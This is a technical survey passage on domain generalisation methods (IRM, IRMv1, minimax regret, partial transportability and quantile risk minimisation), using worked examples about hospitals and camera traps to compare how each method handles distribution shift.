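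Optimisation is harder too, because subtracting one convex function from another can destroy convexity. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a repeated game in which an opponent picks a new combination of domains each round and the learner then updates its predictor. Efficient algorithms do well with ordinary mixtures, but the problem becomes NP-hard once weights may be negative, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. The number of rounds needed to learn still does not grow much, so the added difficulty is mainly computational.

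### Interventions on the inputs

The third choice of $\mathcal{E}$ comes from causal inference. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with a system of three equations:

$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

$\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is fresh random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. $X_1$ can represent a patient's exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the resulting disease, and $X_2$ a blood marker that the disease raises. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The training data come from two hospitals, one with $\sigma^2=10$ and the other with $\sigma^2=20$.

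The best linear predictor that uses both inputs is $0.09X_1+0.91X_2$ at the first hospital and $0.05X_1+0.95X_2$ at the second. The best one that uses only $X_1$ is $X_1$ itself at both hospitals, but it is far less accurate. Its mean squared error at the first hospital is 10, compared with 0.91 for the predictor that uses both inputs, so ERM relies heavily on the marker, $X_2$.

An *intervention* replaces the equation for one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a new hospital does not run the blood test and records a zero for every patient. If $\sigma^2$ is still 10, the first hospital's predictor has a mean squared error of 18.3 at the new hospital, while the predictor that uses only $X_1$ still has an error of 10. Recording a million for every patient instead would make the first predictor's error enormous without changing the other's. When $\mathcal{E}$ contains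 interventions of any size, every linear predictor that gives the marker any weight has an unbounded worst-case risk.

The idea of using this stability to find causes goes back to *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). The method takes data from several experimental settings and keeps every model whose predictive accuracy is the same in all of them. Under the paper's assumptions, the causal model is among those kept with high probability. In practice the method tests subsets of the inputs. This is feasible with ten inputs, but 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets, so it is not feasible with the thousands of pixels in an image.

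### When the causal predictor is minimax optimal

Let $f^*$ be the causal predictor, which outputs the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes. It minimises the largest squared error under the following conditions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of $Y$, and no hidden variable influences both the inputs and $Y$.
- Domains may differ in how the inputs arise, but the mechanism that produces $Y$ from its causes is the same everywhere.
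- $\mathcal{E}$ contains every intervention on the inputs, including those that hold all of them at fixed values.
- The noise in $Y$ has the same finite variance $v$ whatever the inputs are.

The proof takes a few lines. In every domain, the risk of $f^*$ is $v$, the part of $Y$ that nothing can predict. Let $g$ be any other predictor. It must differ from $f^*$ at some input $x_0$. By the third condition, $\mathcal{E}$ contains a domain where every input equals $x_0$, and there

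$$R(g)=v+\big(g(x_0)-f^*(x_0)\big)^2>v$$

So the largest risk of $g$ exceeds that of $f^*$. Krueger and colleagues prove a version of this for a broader class of losses, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar optimality result for squared loss in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015).

The last condition matters less than the others. If the noise varies with the inputs but stays bounded, $f^*$ still has the lowest possible maximum risk, though other predictors may tie with it by making mistakes only where $Y$ is easy to predict. Arjovsky and colleagues also let the noise variance differ between domains within a finite range, which does not change the best prediction.

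The third condition is the demanding one because it requires the predictor to be safe at a hospital where every patient has the same exposure and the same marker level. If no real hospital changes how the marker responds to the disease, discarding the marker multiplies the error at the first training hospital by 11 and has no benefit. Even if some hospitals record zeros, the first hospital's predictor has the lower mean error until those hospitals make up about half of the total (with $\sigma^2=10$ throughout).

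One compromise is to allow interventions on only some of the inputs and to use every feature whose relation to the label is stable under those interventions. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) reports that this is not always minimax optimal either. Using all the stable features is best if the causal graph satisfies a condition that can be tested from data. Otherwise, a subset of them may have a lower worst-case risk.

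### Invariant risk minimisation

Causal variables are rarely given as inputs. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and no single pixel causes an animal to be an ocelot. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, therefore tries to learn suitable features. It looks for a featuriser $\phi$ on which the same classifier $w$ is the best one in every training domain:

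$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), this means the expected label given the features must be the same in every domain where those features occur. In the hospital example, $\phi(x)=x_1$ satisfies the constraint because the best coefficient is 1 at both hospitals. Keeping both inputs violates it because the best coefficients differ between the hospitals.

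The requirement differs from feature alignment, in which the features themselves must have the same distribution in every domain. CORAL would penalise the use of $X_1$ because its variance is 10 at one hospital and 20 at the other. The requirement also differs from equality of risks. The error of $X_1$ alone doubles between the two hospitals, while a predictor based on the marker has a much lower error that is almost equal at both, so the V-REx objective is lower for the marker at every value of $\beta$. Of the methods considered so far, only IRM selects the causal variable here. Under covariate shift, however, every set of features that keeps all the information satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM offers no advantage over ERM, as Krueger and colleagues point out, whereas V-REx may still help a model that is too simple to fit all the domains well.

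The constraint contains a separate minimisation for every domain, which makes it hard to impose on a neural network. The practical version, *IRMv1*, replaces it with a penalty. It treats the whole network $f$ as the featuriser, multiplies the output by a number $w$, and checks whether moving $w$ away from 1 would reduce the risk in each domain:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e\Big[R^e(f)+\lambda\Big(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

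If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f]$. For the predictor $0.97X_2$, it is 0.36 at the first hospital, where smaller outputs would fit better, and −0.22 at the second, where larger outputs would. The squares of these derivatives sum to 0.18. For $X_1$, both derivatives are zero, but its losses at the two hospitals sum to 15, compared with 0.97 for $0.97X_2$. The objective therefore ranks $X_1$ above $0.97X_2$ only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 79.

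In this example the penalty does identify the causal variable. For a general linear predictor $c_1X_1+c_2X_2$ at a hospital with $\sigma^2=s$, the derivative is

$$s\,(c_1^2+2c_1c_2+2c_2^2-c_1-2c_2)+c_2^2$$

It can be zero for both $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if the bracket and $c_2^2$ are both zero, which leaves $c_2=0$ with $c_1$ equal to 0 or 1. Setting $c_1=0$ predicts zero for every patient and has a higher average loss, so the solution is $c_1=1$, which predicts with $X_1$ alone. Two domains are enough here, though the general theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues for linear models requires a number of domains that grows with the number of inputs.

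### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues warned that the simpler penalty might be zero for predictors that are not invariant, and left open whether the average loss would always rule these out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it does not. The label $Y$ and the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ each equal 1 or −1. $X_1$ equals $Y$ 90% of the time in every domain. $X_2$ equals $Y$ 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. The table gives each predictor's loss, which is half the mean squared error, and its output when $X_1=1$. Reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the output, which gives the values for $X_1=-1$. The last row is the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

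| Predictor | Output if $X_2=1$ | Output if $X_2=-1$ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRM ignores $X_2$, as intended, but IRMv1 relies on it even more than ERM does, and raising $\lambda$ increases that reliance. Adding training domains does not help if $X_2$ disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each of them.

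The cause is that the penalty checks only whether one common rescaling of all the outputs would reduce the risk. In the first training domain, the best output is 0.946 when the inputs agree and 0.385 when they disagree. IRMv1's outputs are slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. They cancel in the second training domain as well. Full IRM would detect them, because its classifier may adjust each output separately. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) makes the same point algebraically for the usual classification losses. If $o$ is the network's output before the sigmoid function $\sigma(o)$ converts it to a probability, and the labels are 0 and 1, IRMv1 requires only that

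$$\mathbb{E}_e[o\,y]=\mathbb{E}_e[o\,\sigma(o)]$$

in each domain. That is one equation per domain, where full IRM has one for every possible output.

The example is less damaging than its losses suggest, because all three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$ for every input and therefore an error rate of 10% in every domain. They differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images of coloured digits built to match the example, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, though it did worse in a variant whose network processed shape and colour separately. The example still shows that a predictor can have zero penalty in every training domain without being invariant.

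*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a more serious failure. In its model of the problem, a non-linear classifier can achieve an almost optimal IRM objective while using non-invariant features on most test inputs. It does worse than chance in domains sufficiently unlike the training domains. Kamath and colleagues note that this construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the features can in effect record which domain an example came from. Photographs from fixed cameras may well meet this condition.

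A predictor can be invariant in IRM's sense and still have a risk that changes from domain to domain, so even full IRM can select a poor predictor for the worst case. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two useful invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the second has a loss between 0.455 and 0.50, depending on the domain. If the second has the lower loss in all the training domains, IRM selects it because its average training loss is lower, although its worst-case loss is higher.

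Sampling error also makes it very likely that no useful predictor satisfies the exact constraint, because two domains with the same relation between features and label will show slightly different relations in any finite dataset. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three training domains by at most 0.005 each to imitate sampling error, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the exact IRMv1 constraint. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such discrepancies, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one without data from the test domain.

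Several later methods modify the penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists five from 2022 and 2023 and says that such methods often fail to beat a well-tuned ERM baseline. It cites as evidence Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 comparison, which included IRM but predates all five.

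## Whether the worst case is too conservative a target

Even an algorithm that solved a worst-case problem exactly might be the wrong one to use. Eastwood and colleagues write that minimising the largest risk tends to produce overly conservative predictors, because worst-case outcomes are unlikely in practice. The two papers they cite, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* and *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, study images that an attacker has altered slightly, not images from new hospitals or cameras, so the claim about domains needs its own support. The claim also combines several objections: that nobody picks test domains to be difficult, that robustness reduces accuracy in ordinary domains, that the set of allowed domains is arbitrary, and that one noisy domain can decide the result.

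### Test domains without an adversary

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the worst-case objective as a one-round game in which the learner picks a predictor, and an opponent who has seen it picks the domain where its risk is highest. In practice, no such opponent chooses the hospitals where a predictor is used. Suppose a company uses the worst-case predictor and keeps encountering the domain where it does worst. If an opponent were choosing the domains, the company should keep the same predictor. Without an opponent, the repeated encounters suggest that this domain is common, so it makes sense to switch to the predictor with the lowest risk there.

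In the repeated game, the learner updates its predictor after each round and is scored by the gap between its total loss and that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If the gap per round shrinks to zero, the learner does not have to decide in advance whether to prepare for random or unfavourable domains. When the domains are random draws from one distribution, its average loss approaches the lowest achievable mean risk. When the sequence is so unfavourable that an invariant predictor would have been best, its average loss approaches that predictor's loss.

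This works only if the learner gets labels from each domain it meets and can tolerate some avoidable losses along the way. A company that installs a tumour detector and never learns the true diagnoses cannot update it. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that the one-round game suits safety-critical uses, where even a tiny mistake is fatal. For other uses they call it "far too conservative", and they offer their own game as a supplement to it.

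They also grant that researchers use the worst case as a guarantee, not as a forecast that an adversary will choose the test domain. The absence of an adversary therefore does not refute the objective, but it does mean the user gives up some performance to guard against something improbable. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much performance is lost.

### The price in a linear model

Eastwood and colleagues provide a model simple enough to work out the price exactly. Its structure is that of the earlier example, with a toxin $X_1$, a disease $Y$ and a blood marker $X_2$:

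$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,1),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,s)$$

Only $s$, the variance of the noise in the marker $X_2$, differs between domains. Consider linear predictors with weight $b$ on $X_2$ and $1-b$ on $X_1$. (Weights that do not add up to 1 only add error.) The risk, with squared loss, is

$$R=2(1-b)^2+b^2s$$

The first term is the noise in $Y$ that the predictor does not capture from the marker, and the second is the marker's own noise. When $b=0$, the predictor uses only the cause, and its risk is 2 in every domain.

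The distribution of $s$ is ambiguous because the paper uses LogNormal(0, 0.5) for both the standard deviation and the variance of the marker's noise. In the figures below, the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The logarithm of the variance $s$ therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $s$ has a median of 1 and a mean of 1.65.

For a known $s$, the best weight is $b=2/(2+s)$. Because the risk is linear in $s$, replacing $s$ with its mean gives the average-case optimum, $2/3.65=0.55$. For any $b$ above zero, the risk rises with $s$, so each quantile of the risk is the risk at the same quantile of $s$. The 0.9- and 0.99-quantiles of $s$ are 3.60 and 10.24, and putting them into the formula gives the weights that minimise the corresponding quantiles of the risk. Because $s$ has no upper limit, only $b=0$ has a finite maximum risk.

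| Quantity minimised | $b$ | Mean risk | Median risk | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | **0.90** | 0.71 | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| 0.9-quantile | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 | **1.29** | 2.13 |
| 0.99-quantile | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.50 | **1.67** |
| Maximum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The causal predictor has more than twice the mean risk of the average-case predictor. Its risk is lower only where $s$ exceeds 5.3, in about 5% of domains. (If 0.5 describes the logarithm of the variance instead, the share is about 0.2%.) Averaged over all domains, the risk it adds in the other 95% is about 23 times the risk it saves in those 5%. A user would prefer it only if they considered a unit of risk in those 5% at least 23 times as serious as a unit elsewhere. Some users might, since the average-case predictor's risk exceeds 7 in one domain in a thousand and has no upper limit.

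Most of the increase in mean risk comes from guarding against the worst few domains. Moving from the average-case predictor to the one that minimises the 0.9-quantile of risk raises the mean by only 0.13 and cuts the 0.99-quantile from 3.49 to 2.13. Moving from minimising the 0.99-quantile to minimising the maximum raises the mean by another 0.56 and increases the risk in 99.9% of domains. In this model, the objection that the target is too conservative holds for the maximum but is much weaker for a high quantile.

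The trade-off between average and worst-case performance varies across real datasets. On Waterbirds, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28, a trade many users would accept. On iWildCam, Eastwood and colleagues found that Group DRO had a higher mean risk than ERM over the test cameras. Its maximum risk was also slightly higher, because a low maximum over the training cameras does not ensure a low one over new cameras.

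### Which domains to allow

The predictor that minimises the 0.99-quantile in the linear model also solves the worst-case problem over all domains with $s$ up to 10.24. A chemist who knew from the design of the blood test that $s$ could not exceed 10 would minimise the maximum over that range and get almost the same weight, 0.17. In this model, calling the worst case too conservative means that the allowed set is too large. With more than one kind of shift, the two objectives can differ, because the domains a quantile leaves out can depend on the predictor, while a worst-case objective fixes the set beforehand.

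The choice of set can reverse which feature the worst-case objective favours. Suppose the marker's noise stays at variance 1 but the variance $v$ of the noise in $Y$ can grow without limit. The risk becomes $v(1-b)^2+b^2$, so only $b=1$ has a finite maximum. The worst-case predictor now puts all its weight on the effect and none on the cause, and the causal predictor, which IRM is designed to find, has unbounded risk. If both variances can grow without limit, every predictor has unbounded risk and the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. A user who wants a cautious predictor must therefore specify which mechanisms can change before deciding which feature to trust.

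Eastwood and colleagues consider such restrictions difficult to justify and impossible to test, whether they assume that only the inputs shift, that only the label frequencies shift, or that the mechanism behind $Y$ stays fixed. They admit that their own assumption, independent draws from the meta-distribution, is rarely true either, since hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They propose making it closer to true by choosing 100 US hospitals at random, labelling their data, training on them and deploying the system to all US hospitals. They concede that this would be expensive and slow, and that a newly built hospital could still violate the assumption.

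A quantile computed from one population of hospitals may not hold in another. In the linear model, we can calculate how different the new population must be before the causal predictor is better on average. A predictor with weight $b$ has a mean risk below 2, the causal predictor's risk, as long as the mean of $s$ stays below $2(2-b)/b$. In the original population that mean is 1.65. It would have to reach 5.3 before the causal predictor overtook the average-case predictor. The threshold is 9.2 for the predictor that minimises the 0.9-quantile and 22.5 for the one that minimises the 0.99-quantile. A developer who expects the noise to triple therefore has little reason to discard the marker, but a developer who cannot rule out its complete failure has good reason to do so.

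### Narrowing the set with causal knowledge

Causal knowledge can shrink the allowed set without a guessed numerical limit. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* starts from a diagram that has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences and marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between domains. The allowed set contains every target domain compatible with both the diagram and the data from the training domains. The method searches this set for the domain where a given predictor has the highest risk.

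Although the hidden part of a mechanism could take any form, a finite list of rules covers every possibility when the variables are discrete. If a binary label $Y$ depends on one binary input $X$, each case must follow one of four rules: $Y$ is always 0, $Y$ is always 1, $Y$ copies $X$, or $Y$ is the opposite of $X$. The search therefore only has to find how often each rule must apply to maximise the expected loss, while reproducing the training data and keeping any unmarked mechanism the same in the target domain as in the training domain that shares it. For larger problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms, and the networks for shared mechanisms have the same parameters.

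An example in the paper shows how much such knowledge can be worth. Ten binary causes determine the label, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. A variable $W$ records the hidden factor, but its reliability varies by domain. Another variable, $Z$, equals the label 90% of the time and $W$ the rest of the time. The distributions of the causes and the mechanism of $W$ may change, while the mechanisms of the label and $Z$ may not. In the two training domains and one possible target domain, three predictors had these errors:

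| Predictor | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor is stable but needlessly inaccurate. The earlier proof that it is minimax optimal doesn't apply, because it required the allowed set to include every intervention on the inputs, and the allowed set here excludes interventions on $Z$. The search found a worst-case error of about 5% for the predictor that copies $Z$. Under the equations, the error could reach 10% if $W$ always disagreed with the label, so the search may have missed the true maximum. That would be a serious fault in a safety guarantee, although even 10% is half the causal predictor's error.

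The same search can train a predictor. *Causal robust optimisation* finds the worst compatible domain for the current predictor, generates data from it, and retrains the predictor to minimise its largest error across all the domains generated so far. It then repeats the process. On Colored MNIST, the first generated domain had an almost perfect link between colour and label, so the retrained predictor relied on colour. The next domain reversed the link. Trained on both, the predictor had to use the digit's shape, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%, the best possible there. The worst-case error was roughly 95% for ERM, 90% for Group DRO and 65% for IRM. The paper warns against treating these results as a competition between methods, because the other three had no access to the diagram.

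Someone has to supply that diagram, and if it wrongly treats the mechanism of $Z$ as stable, a predictor that copies $Z$ could be wrong every time. Such assumptions are at least partly testable. If the mechanism is stable, the distribution of $Z$ given the label and $W$ should be the same in both training domains, which a developer can check. No check on the training domains can establish that this distribution will also be the same in the next one.

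### One noisy domain can decide the choice

A worst-case objective concentrates on the domain with the highest risk, even if no predictor could do much better there. It will accept large losses at every other hospital, up to the level of the one with blurry slides, in return for a tiny gain at that one. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a minimal example. In one domain a quantity always equals 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to guess its mean, with squared loss, and only two guesses are available:

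| Guess | Risk in constant domain | Risk in noisy domain | Maximum risk | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

The true mean is 0.1 in the constant domain and 0.5 in the noisy one. A guess of 0.3 is therefore off by 0.2 in both, while 0.6 is off by 0.5 in the constant domain and 0.1 in the noisy one. However, 0.25 of the risk in the noisy domain is noise that no guess can remove, which makes the risk higher there than in the constant domain for both guesses. The guess of 0.6 has the lower worst-case risk because it does slightly better in the noisy domain.

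Their remedy is to subtract from the risk in each domain the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves there. The difference is the predictor's *regret* in that domain, and *minimax regret* minimises the largest one:

$$\min_f\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;\Big[R^e(f)-\min_{g}R^e(g)\Big]$$

The guess of 0.3 has a regret of 0 in the constant domain and 0.03 in the noisy one, so minimax regret selects it. Regret here is relative to the best predictor for each domain, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues use the word for a comparison with one fixed predictor for all rounds.

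In the linear model the two criteria also part ways. Take as the allowed set every domain between the 1st and 99th percentiles of $s$, which run from 0.10 to 10.24:

| Quantity minimised | $b$ | Largest risk in the set | Largest regret in the set | Mean risk over all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.55 | 3.49 | 1.81 | **0.90** |
| Largest risk | 0.16 | **1.67** | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| Largest regret | 0.39 | 2.33 | **0.65** | 0.99 |

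Minimax regret accounts for domains where the marker is poor and for those where it is excellent and ignoring it wastes information. The predictor it selects has a mean risk only 0.09 above the lowest possible. But if $s$ is unbounded, so is the regret of any predictor that uses the marker, and minimax regret also selects the causal predictor.

Minimax regret and the worst-case objective also come with different guarantees. When the task is to estimate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution that has the same centre in every domain but a different variance in each, the minimax-regret guarantee bounds each domain's risk by its own variance plus a sampling error. The worst-case guarantee bounds every domain's risk by the largest variance plus a sampling error. If the variances are 1 and 100, the bound for the lower-variance domain is about 1 under minimax regret and about 100 under the worst-case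 objective.

The sampling error in these results shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples. For squared loss and a convex class of predictors, the error for regret can shrink as fast as $1/n$, but Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which the error for the worst-case objective still shrinks at the slower rate. All these results assume that each test distribution is a reweighted version of the training distribution, so they do not cover a hospital whose slides are unlike any in the training data.

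Subtracting the best achievable risk can also mislead. Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample with three predictors, in which $\epsilon$ is a very small number:

| Predictor | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Maximum risk | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.5** |
| R | $0.5+\epsilon$ | 0.4 | $\mathbf{0.5+\epsilon}$ | $0.5+\epsilon$ |

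Minimax regret selects Q, which is slightly better than R in domain 1 and far worse in domain 2. It does so because regret in domain 1 is measured against predictor P, which is perfect there but useless in domain 2. Neither Q nor R can come close to P's score in domain 1. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best predictor for each domain has overfitted. The risk is greatest in domains with little data. For example, if a camera has contributed only one photograph, a flexible network can fit it perfectly, and every other predictor will then seem to have a large regret for that camera.

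The algorithm for minimax regret resembles Group DRO, but it multiplies each distribution's weight by an exponential of the current regret instead of the loss. It then fits the predictor with the lowest weighted loss. Agarwal and Zhang also show that, as with Group DRO, minimising some fixed weighted average of the losses would give the same solution. The fallen-log objection to Group DRO, based on Arjovsky and colleagues' result, therefore applies to minimax regret too.

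### Domains that are groups of people

Means and quantiles treat domains as interchangeable. This is harmless for camera traps, but if each domain is a population of patients, a user may not accept that a good result for one population makes up for a bad result for another. Suppose 8% of the hospitals in a national dataset are rural. A predictor can then minimise the 0.9-quantile of risk while doing badly at every rural hospital. Minimax regret has a different weakness. If the recorded measurements are poor for one group, no predictor will do well on that group, so a high error there counts as low regret, whereas a worst-case objective still counts that error as high risk.

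*Rural Readiness* defends adversarially chosen domains on similar grounds. The motivation is to build diagnostic tools for rural populations using data from well-funded research hospitals, and the paper presents this as a matter of fairness in who benefits from public research money. Rural patients are not a random draw from the populations these hospitals serve, so a meta-distribution estimated from the hospitals' data may not include them.

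Its definition of success also avoids much of the usual conservatism. Each training domain eliminates the predictors whose error there exceeds a threshold. In any new domain, the learner must do about as well as the worst of the surviving predictors. Any survivor meets this standard, so the learner never has to give up accuracy at the known hospitals to protect against hypothetical ones. If all the survivors do well on a rural population, the learner must too. But if the training data contained no evidence against some predictors that fail badly there, the guarantee allows a high error, even if that population was the reason for wanting a guarantee.

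A relaxed version keeps predictors that fail in up to, say, 1% of the training domains, which greatly reduces the number of examples needed. The paper justifies this by supposing that a few domains may be anomalous, which is plausible for a hospital with a broken scanner. But data from a small population with unusual patients can look just as anomalous, and the relaxed version would also keep predictors that fail on those patients.

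## The probabilistic objective: minimising a quantile of risk

How many failures a user can tolerate depends on the use, and *quantile risk minimisation* (QRM), introduced by Eastwood and colleagues, makes that number a setting of the objective. Its constrained form is

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha$$

The problem is to find the lowest risk level $t$ for which some predictor has risk at most $t$ in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of domains. For a fixed predictor $f$, the smallest such $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of its risk distribution, $q_\alpha(f)$, so solving the problem means minimising $q_\alpha(f)$ over $f$.

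The rewriting is useful because nobody can write down the meta-distribution $Q$, which covers everything that can differ between hospitals, such as scanners, stains and patients. By contrast, the risk distribution covers single numbers, and each training hospital supplies one. Finance has long used this quantile under the name *value at risk*, and control engineers have often replaced worst-case constraints with ones that hold with high probability.

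At $\alpha=1$ the objective differs from the worst case only in ignoring domains of probability zero. This difference disappears if every possible domain has positive probability. It also disappears for a continuous family of domains, such as images rotated by any angle, if the risk changes continuously with the domain and $Q$ assigns positive probability to every small neighbourhood. Setting $\alpha=1$ is therefore usually as cautious as minimising the worst-case risk. At $\alpha=0.5$ the objective matches the average case less reliably, because the median and mean of real risks can be far apart. In the camera-trap results below, ERM has a mean risk of 1.31 and a median of 0.76.

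Conversely, a user can fix $t$ and choose the predictor whose risk stays within it in the most domains. *Rural Readiness* does something close to this with its error threshold. In the ten-domain example, the user would choose C for a limit of 8%, which it meets in nine domains, and B for a limit of 20%, which it meets in all ten.

### From training risks to a smoothed quantile

The algorithm is called *empirical quantile risk minimisation* (EQRM). It first computes the average loss in each of the $N$ training domains, which gives $N$ risks $R_1,\dots,R_N$. It then fits a distribution to them, by default with a *kernel density estimate*, which replaces each risk by a bell curve of width $h$ and averages the curves:

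$$\hat F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-R_i}{h}\right),\qquad h=\Big(\frac{4}{3N}\Big)^{1/5}\hat\sigma$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ risks. The algorithm finds the $t$ at which $\hat F(t)=\alpha$ by bisection, takes a gradient step that lowers this $t$, and repeats with the new risks.

Without smoothing, the estimated quantile would always be one of the training risks, so each gradient step would depend on a single domain. The estimate could also never exceed the largest training risk, which amounts to assuming that no new hospital will be harder than the hardest known one. The bell curve around the largest risk has no upper limit, so the smoothed estimate exceeds that risk when $\alpha$ is high enough.

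A simpler version fits one normal distribution to all the risks. Its quantile has a closed form:

$$\hat q_\alpha(f)=\hat\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean training risk. The multiplier $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. The table applies both versions to the ten-domain example, treating its domains as the training domains:

| Predictor | Unsmoothed, 0.8 | Kernel, 0.8 | Gaussian, 0.8 | Unsmoothed, 0.99 | Kernel, 0.99 | Gaussian, 0.99 |
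|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | 15.3 | 18.6 | 39 | 47.8 | 33.9 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 18 | **18** | **18** | **18** |
| C | **8** | **13.7** | **16.1** | 30 | 36.0 | 26.4 |

Smoothing hardly changes which predictor is chosen, but it changes the estimated quantiles a great deal. The choice switches from C to B when $\alpha$ passes 0.9 without smoothing, about 0.89 with the kernel, and about 0.87 with the Gaussian. A's error is at most 8% in eight of the ten domains, but the kernel estimate of its 0.8-quantile is too high, at 15.3%, because the single error of 39% widens all ten bell curves. The Gaussian estimate of A's 0.99-quantile is too low, at 33.9%, since one domain in ten has already produced the 39% error. Eastwood and colleagues accept that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the predictor is but loses its exact meaning as a probability.

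They also compared three rules for choosing the width $h$. Silverman's rule of thumb performed very well, the rule in the formula above performed well, and a rule that uses the median distance between risks performed poorly. Silverman's rule takes the smaller of the standard deviation and a multiple of the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the risks. For predictor C, the risks in the middle half all equal 8, so the width is zero and the rule does no smoothing, even though one domain has an error of 30%.

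### The Gaussian version and V-REx

The Gaussian formula resembles V-REx, which adds a multiple $\beta$ of the variance to the sum of the risks. For any one predictor, the two objectives agree up to a factor of $N$ when $\beta=N\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\hat\sigma$. Since $\hat\sigma$ differs between predictors, no single $\beta$ reproduces a given $\alpha$ for all of them. The two objectives also respond differently to the scale of the loss. Because the standard deviation has the same units as the risk, doubling every loss doubles the EQRM objective and leaves the choice of predictor unchanged. In V-REx it doubles the sum of the risks but quadruples the variance, so the same $\beta$ gives a stronger penalty.

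Differentiating the Gaussian formula shows how much each domain counts in a training step:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{N}+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\frac{R_i-\hat\mu}{(N-1)\,\hat\sigma}$$

The weights add up to 1. For predictor A at $\alpha=0.9$, the worst domain has a weight of 0.50 and each of the two best has 0.03. At $\alpha=0.99$ these become 0.83 and −0.03, so the gradient step slightly raises the loss on the two best domains. EQRM can therefore behave like risk extrapolation with negative weights, and can also reject a feature that helps in every training domain. In the two-camera example, using the background feature gives errors of 10% and 20%, while ignoring it gives 25% at both cameras. The mean error with the feature is 15% and the standard deviation is 7.1 points, so the Gaussian objective is lower without the feature once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.92, whereas the group DRO objective is always lower with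 it.

### When a level near 1 recovers the causal predictor

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit and differences between the training risks become ever more costly. Suppose the class of predictors contains one with the same risk $r_0$ in every training domain. The predictor that EQRM selects must score at least as well, so

$$\hat\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma\le r_0$$

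If losses cannot be negative, $\hat\sigma$ is at most $r_0/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, which shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In this limit, EQRM finds the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal everywhere. The kernel version has the same property if its width can vanish only when the standard deviation does. The default rule meets this condition, but Silverman's rule does not, and predictor C is a counterexample.

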